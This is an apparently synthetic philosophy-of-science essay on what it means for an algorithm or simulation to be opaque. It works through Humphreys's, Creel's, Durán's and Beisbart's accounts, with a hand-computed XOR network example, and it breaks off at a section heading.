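# Opacity in principle and opacity in practice: what it means for an algorithm to resist every reasoner

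## How an algorithm can be fully written down and still be called opaque

Philosophers and computer scientists call an algorithm opaque when people cannot tell how or why it produces its outputs. The philosopher Paul Humphreys did much to popularize the term. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Carlos Zednik, 2019) explains that his 2009 definition ties opacity to what a particular person does not know about a process. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, but much of the discussion has since moved to machine learning, in which computers extract patterns from data. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks as black boxes that solve problems beyond human ability, while physicists struggle to understand how they reach particular solutions. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even an expert will typically not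 know what pattern a machine-learning system has identified or how it did so.

Taken literally, the claim that an algorithm is opaque seems odd. A computer carries out definite instructions, and an engineer with access to the machine can print all of them, stop the machine at any point and read every number in its memory. If the printout is complete, it is hard to see what could remain unknown.

An algorithm can be fully written down and still be called opaque partly because people often use "algorithm", "program" and "run" interchangeably. An algorithm is a procedure, such as long division, with every step laid down in advance. Having every step laid down may be called algorithmic transparency, and every algorithm has it by definition. (The computer scientist Zachary Lipton uses the phrase for something more demanding, an understanding of the procedure that trains a network.) A program is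 a text in a programming language that carries out an algorithm, and many different programs can carry out the same one. A run is a single execution of a program on a particular machine with particular data.

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register some 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but about 100 of them. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), reports that physicists there were considering neural networks for the sorting, and that some of them objected. The networks were faster than the old procedures, but even with the full instructions available, nobody could explain why one collision was interesting and another was not.

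### A neural network of nine numbers

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units in layers. As Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set it out, each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that fix what the network computes. (Specialists call the added constants biases and keep "weight" for the multipliers; here "weights" covers both.)

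The standard teaching example is small enough to work by hand. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville give it in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). The task is the exclusive-or function: given two inputs, each 0 or 1, return 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise return 0. The network computes two intermediate values, which specialists call hidden values, and then combines them:

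$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Here "max" picks the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so a negative sum becomes 0. There are only four possible inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

All four outputs are right, and the reason is easy to explain. The first hidden value counts the ones in the input. The second is 0 unless both inputs are 1, in which case subtracting it twice cancels the count. Without the "max", the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the best such sum returns 0.5 for every input.

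Nine numbers define this network: four multipliers on the inputs (all equal to 1), two constants in the hidden layer (0 and −1), two multipliers on the hidden values (1 and −2) and a final constant (0). The textbook's numbers were chosen by hand, but in practice training finds them. Training needs examples, each an input with its desired output, and a loss, which is a formula for how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. If the loss is the average squared error over the four inputs, and the −2 starts out as −1 while the other eight numbers are already right, the network returns 1 for (1, 1) instead of 0, and the loss is 1/4.

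The slope of the loss with respect to that number is 1/2 at that point, so lowering the number lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the usual method, moves the number in the direction opposite to the slope, by a chosen fraction of the slope. With a fraction of one half, −1 becomes −1.25, the faulty output falls from 1 to 0.75, and the loss falls to about 0.14. Further steps bring the number arbitrarily close to −2. Real training adjusts all the weights at once in this way.

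The training procedure is easily confused with the trained network, but they are different algorithms. People wrote the training procedure, and it fits on a page. The trained network is the function from inputs to outputs that exists once the weights are set. Stein and Raidl distinguish two corresponding kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained function encodes. Learning opacity is a failure to understand how the weights changed during training, which they note affects even designers with full access to the process.

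The basic recipe stays the same when the nine numbers become billions. Each step is still simple arithmetic on numbers that anyone with access can print, but the amount grows beyond what a person could do in a lifetime. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts current language models at hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to use each of a billion weights once, and about 3,200 years for a hundred billion.

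The other change is where the numbers come from. Gradient descent would usually not find clean whole numbers like those above, as *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes of its own example, and the numbers it does find depend on its starting values. The training examples specify only the final output, not what the inner layers should compute, which is why those layers are called "hidden". A large trained network does not come with labels like the ones a reader can attach to each hidden value in the small network ("counts the ones", "both are ones").

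Wetzel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interpretation. A mechanistic interpretation explains how the mathematical operations inside the network produce the solution. A functional interpretation describes the whole function from input to output, apart from the elementary operations. For exclusive-or, each takes a sentence or two. For a large network, a bare list of the operations is immensely long, and there may be no known functional interpretation. But size alone shows only that a short account is not apparent from the weights, not that none exists.

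### Secrecy, skill and scale

People who call an algorithm opaque may have different obstacles in mind. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016): deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning.

Secrecy is common in commercial systems that make decisions about people. Páez (2025), in *Explainability of Algorithms*, treats it as an entirely different type of opacity from the technical one, because a firm is hiding, for proprietary reasons, something that others might be able to follow. If the firm publishes its code, its weights and the data behind them, the secrecy ends, though other difficulties may remain. Opacity that comes from a lack of skill can also be removed. Someone who has never seen a programming language cannot understand a page of code, but a programming course can teach them to read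 the same page.

Neither remedy solves the problem of scale. The engineers who build a large network have all its weights and all the relevant training, yet they too find it opaque. Burrell attributed this third obstacle to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the demands of human-scale reasoning.

Scale is less of an excuse in practice than this may suggest. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control how much technical opacity there is because they choose which algorithm to use, that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that useful disclosures are often feasible even when nobody can explain the algorithm. These points may be most of what matters to a court or regulator. But they don't answer the theoretical question, because avoiding opaque algorithms doesn't show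 what could be known about the ones people do use.

Secrecy and lack of skill are therefore not relevant here, and Creel sets both aside at the start to concentrate on the opacity that skilled and knowledgeable people face. She then asks what such people would need to know, and her answer follows the distinction between algorithm, program and run.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out. Climate models show how even a program written entirely by people can lack it. Teams build these models over years from separate parts for the oceans, clouds, ice and other systems, and keep the parts working together with "kludges", local fixes that have no basis in theory. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer follow the procedure in the model's description.

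Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Cosmologists knew what the packages were meant to compute but not enough about how the code computed it.

Run transparency is knowledge of one execution of a program, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays, for example, can flip single bits in the electronics of telescopes flown on balloons. The output can then be wrong even though the algorithm and the code are correct, and examining either one would not reveal the cause.

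Creel argues that any of her three kinds of transparency can exist without the others. With a trained network's weights and a new image, she observes, one could trace the response of every neuron through the layers and predict how the network will classify the image. In this sense, at least for smaller networks, one can know how the code works. Yet it would remain unclear why the network classified the image successfully and how much each neuron contributed. She concludes that the network lacks functional transparency, by which she means knowledge of the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. A list of weights need not supply those rules, even if one holds that the formula with its weights is the algorithm. A trained network can therefore have full algorithmic transparency, with every step written down, and still lack functional transparency.

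### Predicting, checking, knowing why, understanding why

Even experts with complete access to an algorithm can mean several things when they say that nobody knows what it is doing. Four of these meanings need to be distinguished.

Predicting an output means saying what the algorithm will return before it does. With Creel's traced image, for example, anyone who works through the layers with pencil and paper, or on a second computer, can state the classification in advance.

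Checking that an output is correct can be far easier than predicting it. If a program factors 8,051 into 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the result, while finding those factors unaided takes some labour. Most simulations have no such shortcut, so checking them means going back over the computation. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, notes that simulations contain too many computations for anyone to do this by hand. The usual term is that they are not surveyable, meaning that no human can check them step by step. Even a successful check of this kind shows only that the computation followed its rules, and a neural network can misclassify a wolf as a dog even when its output is computed exactly as its weights specify.

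Knowing why an output arose means knowing an explanation of it, which may take little effort. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil that the exclusive-or network returns 0 for (1, 1) because the second hidden value cancels the first. The pupil can then know, on the teacher's word, why it returns 0 without having done the sum. Beisbart allows that a person may have an explanation from testimony and be unable to carry out the inference herself.

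Understanding why requires more. On the philosopher Alison Hills's account, which Beisbart adopts, a person who understands why grasps how the outcome depends on its explanation, and shows this by working out what would follow if the explanation were slightly different. The teacher could test this by asking the pupil what the network would do if the −2 were −1. If she understands, she can see that the cancellation is now only partial, so (1, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the other outputs stay the same. The network then computes ordinary "or", which returns 1 when at least one input is 1. If she has only memorised the teacher's sentence, she has no way to work this out.

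It is disputed whether knowing the complete trace of a computation amounts to knowing why it produced its outcome. Beisbart counts an account of the starting state and all the computations that followed as one genuine explanation of the outcome, though one far too detailed for a human to know. Creel's remarks on the traced image suggest otherwise, since the trace is available there but the reason for the success is still unclear. The disagreement makes little difference for humans, who cannot take in the trace of a large network anyway, but it matters a good deal for a reasoner who could.

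Most of the obstacles so far have been human limits. People don't live long enough to finish the multiplication, forget the first layer by the time they reach the last, and can reason in only a few dimensions at a time. Opacity is practical if it would disappear given more time, memory, skill, access or better tools, and principled if it would remain for any reasoner, however powerful. Boge and Grünke call principled opacity "fundamental" in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*. The demon is an imagined reasoner who can carry out every step of any computation.

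Papers that call opacity "intrinsic" or "irreducible" do not always mean that no reasoner could overcome it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* calls the opacity of large models intrinsic to their mathematical complexity, in contrast to opacity caused by secrecy or poor documentation, but opacity that is intrinsic in this sense could still affect only reasoners with small memories. Stein and Raidl suggest that some sources of opacity may be irreducible because nobody could remove them without fundamentally altering how the systems learn, which leaves open whether a much better reasoner could understand them. Burrell describes a mismatch between the mathematics and the human mind, which might not exist for a different kind of mind. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, does make a claim about opacity in principle, arguing that in some cases the agent's limitations do not explain the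 opacity at all.

We need to ask whether he is right about each of the four tasks separately. A reasoner with unlimited time and a perfect memory could clearly finish the 3,200 years of multiplication. It is less clear that such a reasoner could predict or check every algorithm's output. Even a reasoner who did both might not know why the outputs arose, or understand the algorithm.

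## Humphreys's definition: steps that an agent does not or cannot know

Humphreys's first account of opacity, in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, dealt only with computer simulations. A simulation starts from an initial state of a model, such as today's weather, and computes a later state, such as next week's. Humphreys wrote that the relationship between the two states is often opaque because most of the steps in between "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart).

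Five years later he defined opacity for processes in general. Two other philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that people now have to evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, and that this is new. He gave two definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".)

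The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let R be the set of relevant elements, let K stand for "X knows e at time t", and let the diamond mean "it is possible, given X's nature, that".

$$\text{Opaque to } X \text{ at } t:\quad \exists e \in R\ \ \neg K_{X,t}(e)$$

$$\text{Essentially opaque to } X:\quad \neg \Diamond_X\, \exists t\ \forall e \in R\ \ K_{X,t}(e)$$

Both definitions are about processes. As San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, this means that the process of carrying out an equation or algorithm can be opaque, rather than the equation or algorithm itself. For a computer program, that process is a run.

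Both are also relative to an agent, who may be a group. When Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables in revolutionary France, each worker did one small step without seeing the whole. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how the mathematician in charge could still, in principle, check every step. Humphreys thinks that most simulations, by contrast, are so fast and complex that no group of people can in practice reproduce or understand them.

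The time matters because people learn, so a process that is opaque to a student in September may be clear to her by Christmas. It also matters when somebody has to act on an output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to language models and asks whether the person responsible can follow the steps in time to make a decision. He writes that at present neither users nor engineers can follow them while the model is running, and that it isn't obvious that they always could afterwards.

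The word "all" makes ordinary opacity very common, since one unknown element is enough. A process can be essentially opaque even if X could know any single one of its elements. For example, anyone could do any one of a simulation's additions on paper, but nobody could do them all.

### What "given the nature of X" rules out

The clause about X's nature is the hardest to interpret. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider several readings of "impossible". If it means logically impossible, the definition seems to cover nothing, because a person could know every step of a simulation without contradiction. If it means impossible given X's essence, we first need to know what a person's essence is, and philosophers have argued about essences since Aristotle. If it means physically impossible, the answer depends on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle for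 a common-sense reading, in which whatever people can't do with finite time, space and minds is impossible for them.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads the clause similarly. For him, opacity is essential exactly to the extent that an agent has no realistic way past some set of real-world constraints. Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, includes limited money and computing power among the constraints, and adds that better analytic techniques can reduce what is impossible. This may be a sensible way to talk about engineering, but it stretches the word "nature", because an agent who can end the opacity by buying a faster computer was not limited by their nature.

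On any of these readings, essential opacity requires more than present ignorance. A student who hasn't yet read a ten-line program doesn't know its steps, but she could learn them in an afternoon. She could not get through every step of a large simulation, however long she worked at it.

Essential opacity is also weaker than opacity to everyone, which would require the second formula to hold for every possible X. A simulation of this kind is essentially opaque to human beings, but its opacity is only practical, because a reasoner who lived long enough and forgot nothing could work through every step. This would not trouble Humphreys. He accepts arguments about what is possible in principle when they aim to show that some knowledge is impossible even in principle. But he thinks philosophers of science should attend to what people can do in practice, and he calls it a "philosophical fantasy"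 to imagine a computer that calculates every state instantly.

He also mentions a way opacity could end without any change in human beings. Many simulations exist because nobody has a formula that solves the model's equations, so a computer has to approximate the solution step by step. If mathematicians found such a formula, Humphreys writes, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Suppose, for example, that a computer adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time. Nobody could follow all the additions, but the running total after k numbers is k(k + 1)/2, so anyone with the formula can work out the total at any point, including the final 500,000,000,500,000,000.

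This makes "essential" look too strong, since discovering a formula doesn't change anyone's nature. Humphreys could answer that the long computation is as hard to follow as before, and that the formula only lets people skip it. But then essential opacity matters less than it seemed, because people may be able to replace an opaque process with a transparent one that gives the same result.

### How big is a relevant element?

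Everything so far has relied on the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", but Humphreys says little about which elements are relevant except that it depends on the kind of process. For comparison, he notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. He also notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens between input and output to trust the display.

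Beisbart finds Humphreys's definition unclear in two ways. First, "knowing" an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, which numbers go in and come out, or whether its result is correct. Second, and more seriously, one can divide a computation into elements as coarsely or as finely as one likes.

Suppose a simulation computes a comet's position once for each day of a year. If each daily position is an element, there are 365 elements. All of them seem relevant, but an astronomer can print them out and read them in a few minutes, so the simulation isn't opaque to her. If each addition and multiplication is an element, there may be millions, and she can't know them all. But it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and her ignorance of irrelevant elements doesn't make the simulation opaque. With either size of element, Humphreys's definition seems to miss the opacity he wanted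 to define. He also can't leave the choice to the agent's interests, since, as Beisbart observes, many processes would then stop being opaque to people simply because they didn't care about them.

The dilemma is a good one, but it depends on leaving the astronomer's purpose unstated. No particular multiplication matters to her if she wants to know where the comet will be in June, but they all matter if she wants to be certain that the June position is correct, because a mistake in any one of them could make the later results wrong. Humphreys seems to have the second purpose in mind when he says that no human can "examine and justify" every element of the process.

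### Surveying the steps of a justification

Durán and Formanek base their repair on that purpose and treat the process as an argument. In a simulation, the initial conditions and the model's equations are the premises, the computations are the steps, and the outcome is the conclusion. The relevant elements are then the steps of the justification, however small.

A person may not know these steps because she has no access to them, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them faster than she can read. She may also have access to every step and still be unable to check them all. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if and only if it is finite in length and checkable in finite time, and they add that the time available depends on the agent. Their revised definition calls a process opaque when the agent "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. The "and"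 has to be read as "or". Otherwise, a process would not be opaque to someone who had a complete printout of the steps but could never check it, even though Durán and Formanek introduce surveying because access is not enough.

An agent can rely on what she already knows. Someone who knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may accept its result without re-examining its internal steps. If she knows the rest of the hardware equally well and writes a short machine-code program that prints "hello world", she can justify every step, so the run is not opaque to her.

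The notion of surveyability comes from a dispute about the proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needed a fifth colour, and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one configuration of regions from a list of more than 1,000. But each configuration on the list is "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest map of this kind, so no map needs a fifth colour. Appel and Haken used a computer to show that the configurations are reducible, because no person could have done so by hand in a reasonable time.

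Beisbart recounts how philosophers responded to Appel and Haken's proof. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof is surveyable only if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and concluded that theirs is not. Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations and simply used a computer to do it.

Beisbart notes that one could say the same about simulations. If Teller is right, a scientist who repeats a simulation on a second, independently programmed machine has surveyed it, and few simulations need to stay opaque. But the second run has about as many steps as the first, and nobody has gone through its steps by hand. When the two machines agree, the scientist has good evidence that the outcome is correct, but she still hasn't followed the argument that leads to it, which Tymoczko thought a proof should let people do.

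The dispute hardly matters for a reasoner without human limits, because such a reasoner could check every step of any computation that ends, with or without a machine.

Julian Newman doubts that opacity is unavoidable, even for human beings, and treats it as a symptom of poor software engineering. Durán and Formanek quote his 2016 argument that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because a program built from separate modules lets people reduce errors at the start, find and correct those that remain, and add new parts systematically.

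Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the details of lower levels from people working at higher ones, so a programmer may be unable to relate her program to what the machine physically does. They also cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that nobody could test every path through a piece of software on a human timescale. For example, a program with 80 independent yes-or-no branches has about 10²⁴ possible paths, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 38 million years to test them all.

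Newman's case is stronger than this exchange suggests. Someone who has proved that a module is correct for every input doesn't need to check it again each time the program uses it, just as someone who understands a half-adder doesn't need to recheck each one. Mathematicians use induction to justify statements about infinitely many numbers without trying each number, and a proof about a program can cover all 10²⁴ paths in the same way. So the fact that nobody can inspect every element doesn't show that nobody can justify them all. But Newman's remedy works best for programs that people write in parts, each with a stated job. The climate models and their kludges fall well short of that, and in a trained network nobody decides in advance what each weight will do.

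Beisbart objects instead that Durán and Formanek have renamed an old problem. Modellers call it verification, which means making sure that a program solves its equations correctly. They usually do this by testing the program on problems whose solutions they already know.

### Different people, different elements

Checking is only one reason to want to know about a computation. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik counts an element as relevant if an agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. An engineer might cite the magnetisation of a piece of hardware, a string of binary digits, or the goal that the string represents. Zednik regards all three as legitimate explanations that suit different people.

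His example is a bank that uses machine learning to estimate the risk of a loan. The tellers who enter an applicant's details need to know what kind of data goes under income, date of birth and home address, and that they should pass the risk score on to the back office. The engineers who maintain the system need to identify the variables that turn those details into a risk score. These may be the network's weights, or more abstract patterns it has learned that don't correspond to single weights.

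This partly answers Beisbart's worry about arbitrary interests, because a teller's job determines what she needs to know whether or not she cares about it. Oddly, it also means that the system may be opaque to the engineer and transparent to the teller, even though the engineer knows far more about it, because the teller needs to know so little. That is harmless if the aim is to decide who should receive which explanation. But it also means that we cannot say what is opaque to an ideal reasoner until we specify what the reasoner is trying to do.

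Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, look for relevant elements that every algorithm has. They choose the input, the procedure and the output, and call an algorithm opaque to an agent if she lacks a justification for any one of them. They put this into a formal logic:

$$O_x \leftrightarrow \neg K\varphi_1 \lor \neg \Box\varphi_2 \lor \neg B\varphi_3$$

An algorithm is opaque to an agent if the agent does not know its input, has no evidence for its procedure, or does not believe its output. For example, the user of a face-recognition network may not know which images it learned from, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo count as opacity of the input. She may not know what the hidden layers do. Or she may not believe the output, because she knows that two photographs show the same person and the network has classified them as different people.

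Separating the three is useful because a remedy for one need not help with the others. Publishing the training images, for example, does not reveal what the hidden layers do. The condition on the output is harder to defend. If we change the −2 in the exclusive-or network to −1, the network wrongly returns 1 for (1, 1). A pupil who can see all nine numbers knows that this answer is wrong and can explain exactly how the mistake arises. But she has no justification for believing the output, so on this definition the network is opaque to her. The condition on the procedure, by contrast, is weak, because in their logic a single body of evidence in favour of a procedure is enough, even if the agent also has evidence against the procedure.

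So far opacity has been all or nothing, so a process is as opaque to someone who has missed one step in a million as to someone who has missed them all. Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers could define partial opacity for themselves. San Pedro takes up the idea, arguing that a process can be more opaque to a person today than next year, more opaque to her than to her colleague, and more opaque than some other process. Essential opacity then sets a lower limit, determined by the agent's capacities, on how opaque the process can be to her. Greif also speaks of degrees, and distinguishes differences between individuals, who vary in knowledge and interests, from differences between populations of agents, which vary in how much and what kind of information they can process.

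San Pedro leaves open how to measure the degrees, and the obvious measure brings back the problem of size. Suppose the astronomer knows all 365 positions of her comet, and the computer performed 10,000 operations to find each one. She knows 100 per cent of the elements if we count positions, but only 0.01 per cent if we count operations, since she knows the results of 365 out of 3.65 million. We can still make some comparisons without a measure, because a person who knows everything her colleague knows, plus something else relevant, faces less opacity than he does. But there may be no answer to how opaque a given simulation is.

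### Trusting an output that nobody has surveyed

Durán and Formanek think that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's output without surveying every step. If they couldn't, they would have no justification for believing most of their simulations' results. Durán and Formanek call their account computational reliabilism and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A reliable machine that has made one good cup is more likely to make another than a bad machine that made one by luck, and the drinker doesn't have to know what happens inside.

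Goldman didn't require the believer to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask more of scientists. They think a researcher who trusts a simulation because it passed some test must be able to give reasons for trusting the test. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons stops.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory from simulations to machine learning. In the current version, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one that produces true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. It must tend to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough. Durán uses three types of "reliability indicators" to judge this: technical performance, such as error rates and comparisons with independent data; whether the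 builders drew on accepted theories and expert knowledge; and how the wider scientific community receives the outputs.

Wu and Zhang's network for recognising criminals from their faces illustrates why Durán thinks performance alone is not enough. The computer scientists trained it in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs, and it scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still considers the system unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any established work on crime.

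Durán's verdict is convincing, but it doesn't follow easily from his definition. If the network gave true answers about most people over an appropriate range of faces, it would be reliable, whatever its builders knew about criminology. The lack of a scientific basis is better understood as a reason to expect it to do badly on new faces. He himself wonders whether it would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set.

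The role of the wider community is clearer with BenevolentAI, a system that links data on diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with immune deficiencies, and the researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the system.

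Durán concedes that indicators can conflict, that he has no general way to weigh them, and that new ones may replace old ones. These are serious gaps in a working method, but they don't undermine the main idea. People justifiably rely on thermometers and telescopes without surveying what happens inside them, and it would be strange to demand more of a computer. The reply is weakest where independent checks are scarce. Durán notes that the phenomena an algorithm describes are often out of reach, and scientists then have to rely on the other indicators because they can compare few outputs with the facts.

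Humphreys thought opacity takes away more than justification. He also wrote that people cannot understand the details of the computation, and he quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would find in it the properties that interest us, such as turbulence or temperature. Knowing that the computer is reliable would not help anyone find these properties.

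Even a complete survey might not be enough for understanding. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation and has checked every step. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. She might still fail to grasp that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one, or be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. If Susan can lack understanding after checking everything, someone who has checked nothing and relies on a good track record is no better off. According to reliabilism, that person could at most be justified in accepting an explanation from a reliable source, and would then be in the same position as the pupil who had memorised her teacher's sentence.

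A medical case that Durán discusses shows why the difference matters. A neural network that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia rated those with asthma as low-risk, and so less likely to need a hospital bed. The finding was statistically accurate, but the patients had not all received the same care, as physicians tend to assume when they read such a prediction. Durán takes this to show that accuracy and expert knowledge do not suffice for reliability, and he can fairly say that the network was unreliable as a guide to who needs a bed. But somebody had to ask why the risk was low to discover this. To work out that the risk would rise if the care stopped, a physician had to know that the care had kept it low, not only that the network was usually right.

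## Opacity as resistance to knowledge and understanding

Humphreys, and later Durán and Formanek, defined a computational process as opaque to people who do not know its steps or cannot check them. Beisbart starts instead from the everyday meaning of "opaque", which is hard to see through or hard to understand. He therefore takes a method's opacity to be its disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, and then works out which knowledge and which understanding matter.

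What to ask about a method depends on what people use it for. Scientists run a simulation to learn what happens in a model under given conditions. Suppose a climate simulation returns the number 0.44. Beisbart calls this number the output. The outcome is what the number means in the model, for example that the sea rises by 0.44 metres. The result is what scientists then conclude about the real sea. Since they ran the simulation to get the outcome, the natural question is why the outcome arose.

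He defines a single use of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists in the default setting find it difficult to know and to understand why the outcome arose. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are opaque.

Scientists are in the default setting when they have built the simulation and run it for the first time. They know its variables, model and program details, but they have not yet learned how it behaves by running it hundreds of times. The word "typical" allows for exceptions, such as a run that may be easy to understand because its starting conditions are so symmetrical that a formula gives the answer.

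Opacity comes in degrees because difficulty does, so a yes-or-no verdict requires choosing a standard that suits the context. The definition also applies to methods other than simulation, such as particle accelerator experiments. Durán and Formanek's definition does not apply to them, because an experiment does not justify its outcome the way an argument justifies its conclusion.

### Ignorance, difficulty and impossibility

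A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a method can be opaque even if nobody has tried to understand it, because people would struggle if they tried.

Humphreys's basic definition mentions only what a person does not know. Beisbart objects that a person may not know something even though nothing prevents her from learning it. A chemist who has never opened the spreadsheet her colleague uses to convert temperatures doesn't know how it works, but she could see the formula in two clicks.

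He also refuses to define opacity as the impossibility of knowing or understanding, the idea behind Humphreys's essential opacity. By that definition, nobody could ever overcome opacity, yet scientists do learn, slowly and with effort, how their simulations behave. This is a good reason not to reserve "opaque" for what is impossible to know or understand. But some things may be impossible to understand, and anyone asking whether such things exist needs a separate term for them.

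The definition also does not specify the cause of the difficulty. For Humphreys, the cause is the huge number of steps. But Beisbart cites Cyrille Imbert's observation that experts from different fields often run a simulation together, and that expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole. This difficulty has little to do with the number of steps, so a definition based on that number would miss it, just as defining deafness as damage to the inner ear would leave out people who are deaf for other reasons.

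But the definition explains very little. If opacity is difficulty in knowing and understanding, we can't explain why scientists find a simulation hard to understand by saying that it is opaque. Beisbart (2026) returns to this choice in a chapter on machine learning. Philosophers can use "opacity" as an umbrella term for the difficulties people have in achieving various things with machine learning, or they can keep it for a more specific problem that helps to explain those difficulties. His 2021 definition is closer to the first use, because it covers what people struggle to achieve and not what stops them.

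### What a perfect checker might miss

Beisbart argues that a definition of opacity has to include understanding. He holds that a simulation is fully transparent only to someone who grasps how its values are connected and can say what a change would do. In his view, Susan, the super-scientist who has checked every computation in a simulation, could still be unable to do either.

Most philosophers who write about understanding would accept something like the second premise. The claim that a perfect checker may miss the connections is more doubtful.

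In Beisbart's illustration, a variable v rises above 1 because of its own earlier value and the values of two other variables. Suppose the computer adds the three earlier values, which were 0.82, 0.12 and 0.11. Susan wants to check that the new value, 1.05, is correct. The obvious way is to add the three numbers herself, and she could hardly do that without realising that the new value depends on them. She could also easily work out that if the first number had been 0.72, the sum would have been 0.95 and v would have stayed below 1.

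So a checker who recalculates each step does seem to grasp how it is connected to the one before. The premise is more plausible if Susan checks in some other way, such as comparing her printout with one from a second machine. If all the numbers agreed, she would have good evidence that the values are right, but she might have no idea which were calculated from which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Stephen Grimm's view that what a person grasps in understanding something is like a map of dependences. An arrow from Z to S means that changing Z changes S, and further arrows lead from S to X and R. Susan might learn from a printout that Z was 3 and S was 5, but she would not understand the system unless she could also follow the arrows and work out what would happen to S, X and R if Z were 4.

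By recalculating, the checker learns how each step leads to the next, but she may not see where a long chain of steps leads. If a change at step 10 alters a thousand values at step 11, and these alter others, she has to redo all the later steps to learn how the outcome changes. She has only checked the run that actually took place. So a checker with limited time can check one run without being able to say how others would go. It is much less clear that this is true of a checker who could do any calculation instantly.

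Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires any special ability. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that the abilities involved, such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, are the same kind that ordinary knowledge involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a traffic light. A driver knows that the light is red only if she would have got the colour right had it been different, so even simple knowledge involves responding correctly to altered cases. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, also classes understanding as a kind of knowledge, but thinks that grasping something differs from the mental act that often accompanies knowing it.

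If Sullivan is right, Susan does not yet know which facts explain which, and she would understand if she knew this properly. Whether we call it knowledge or understanding, she lacks something that matters, but it doesn't follow that every perfect checker must lack it.

### Three explanations of one sea-level rise

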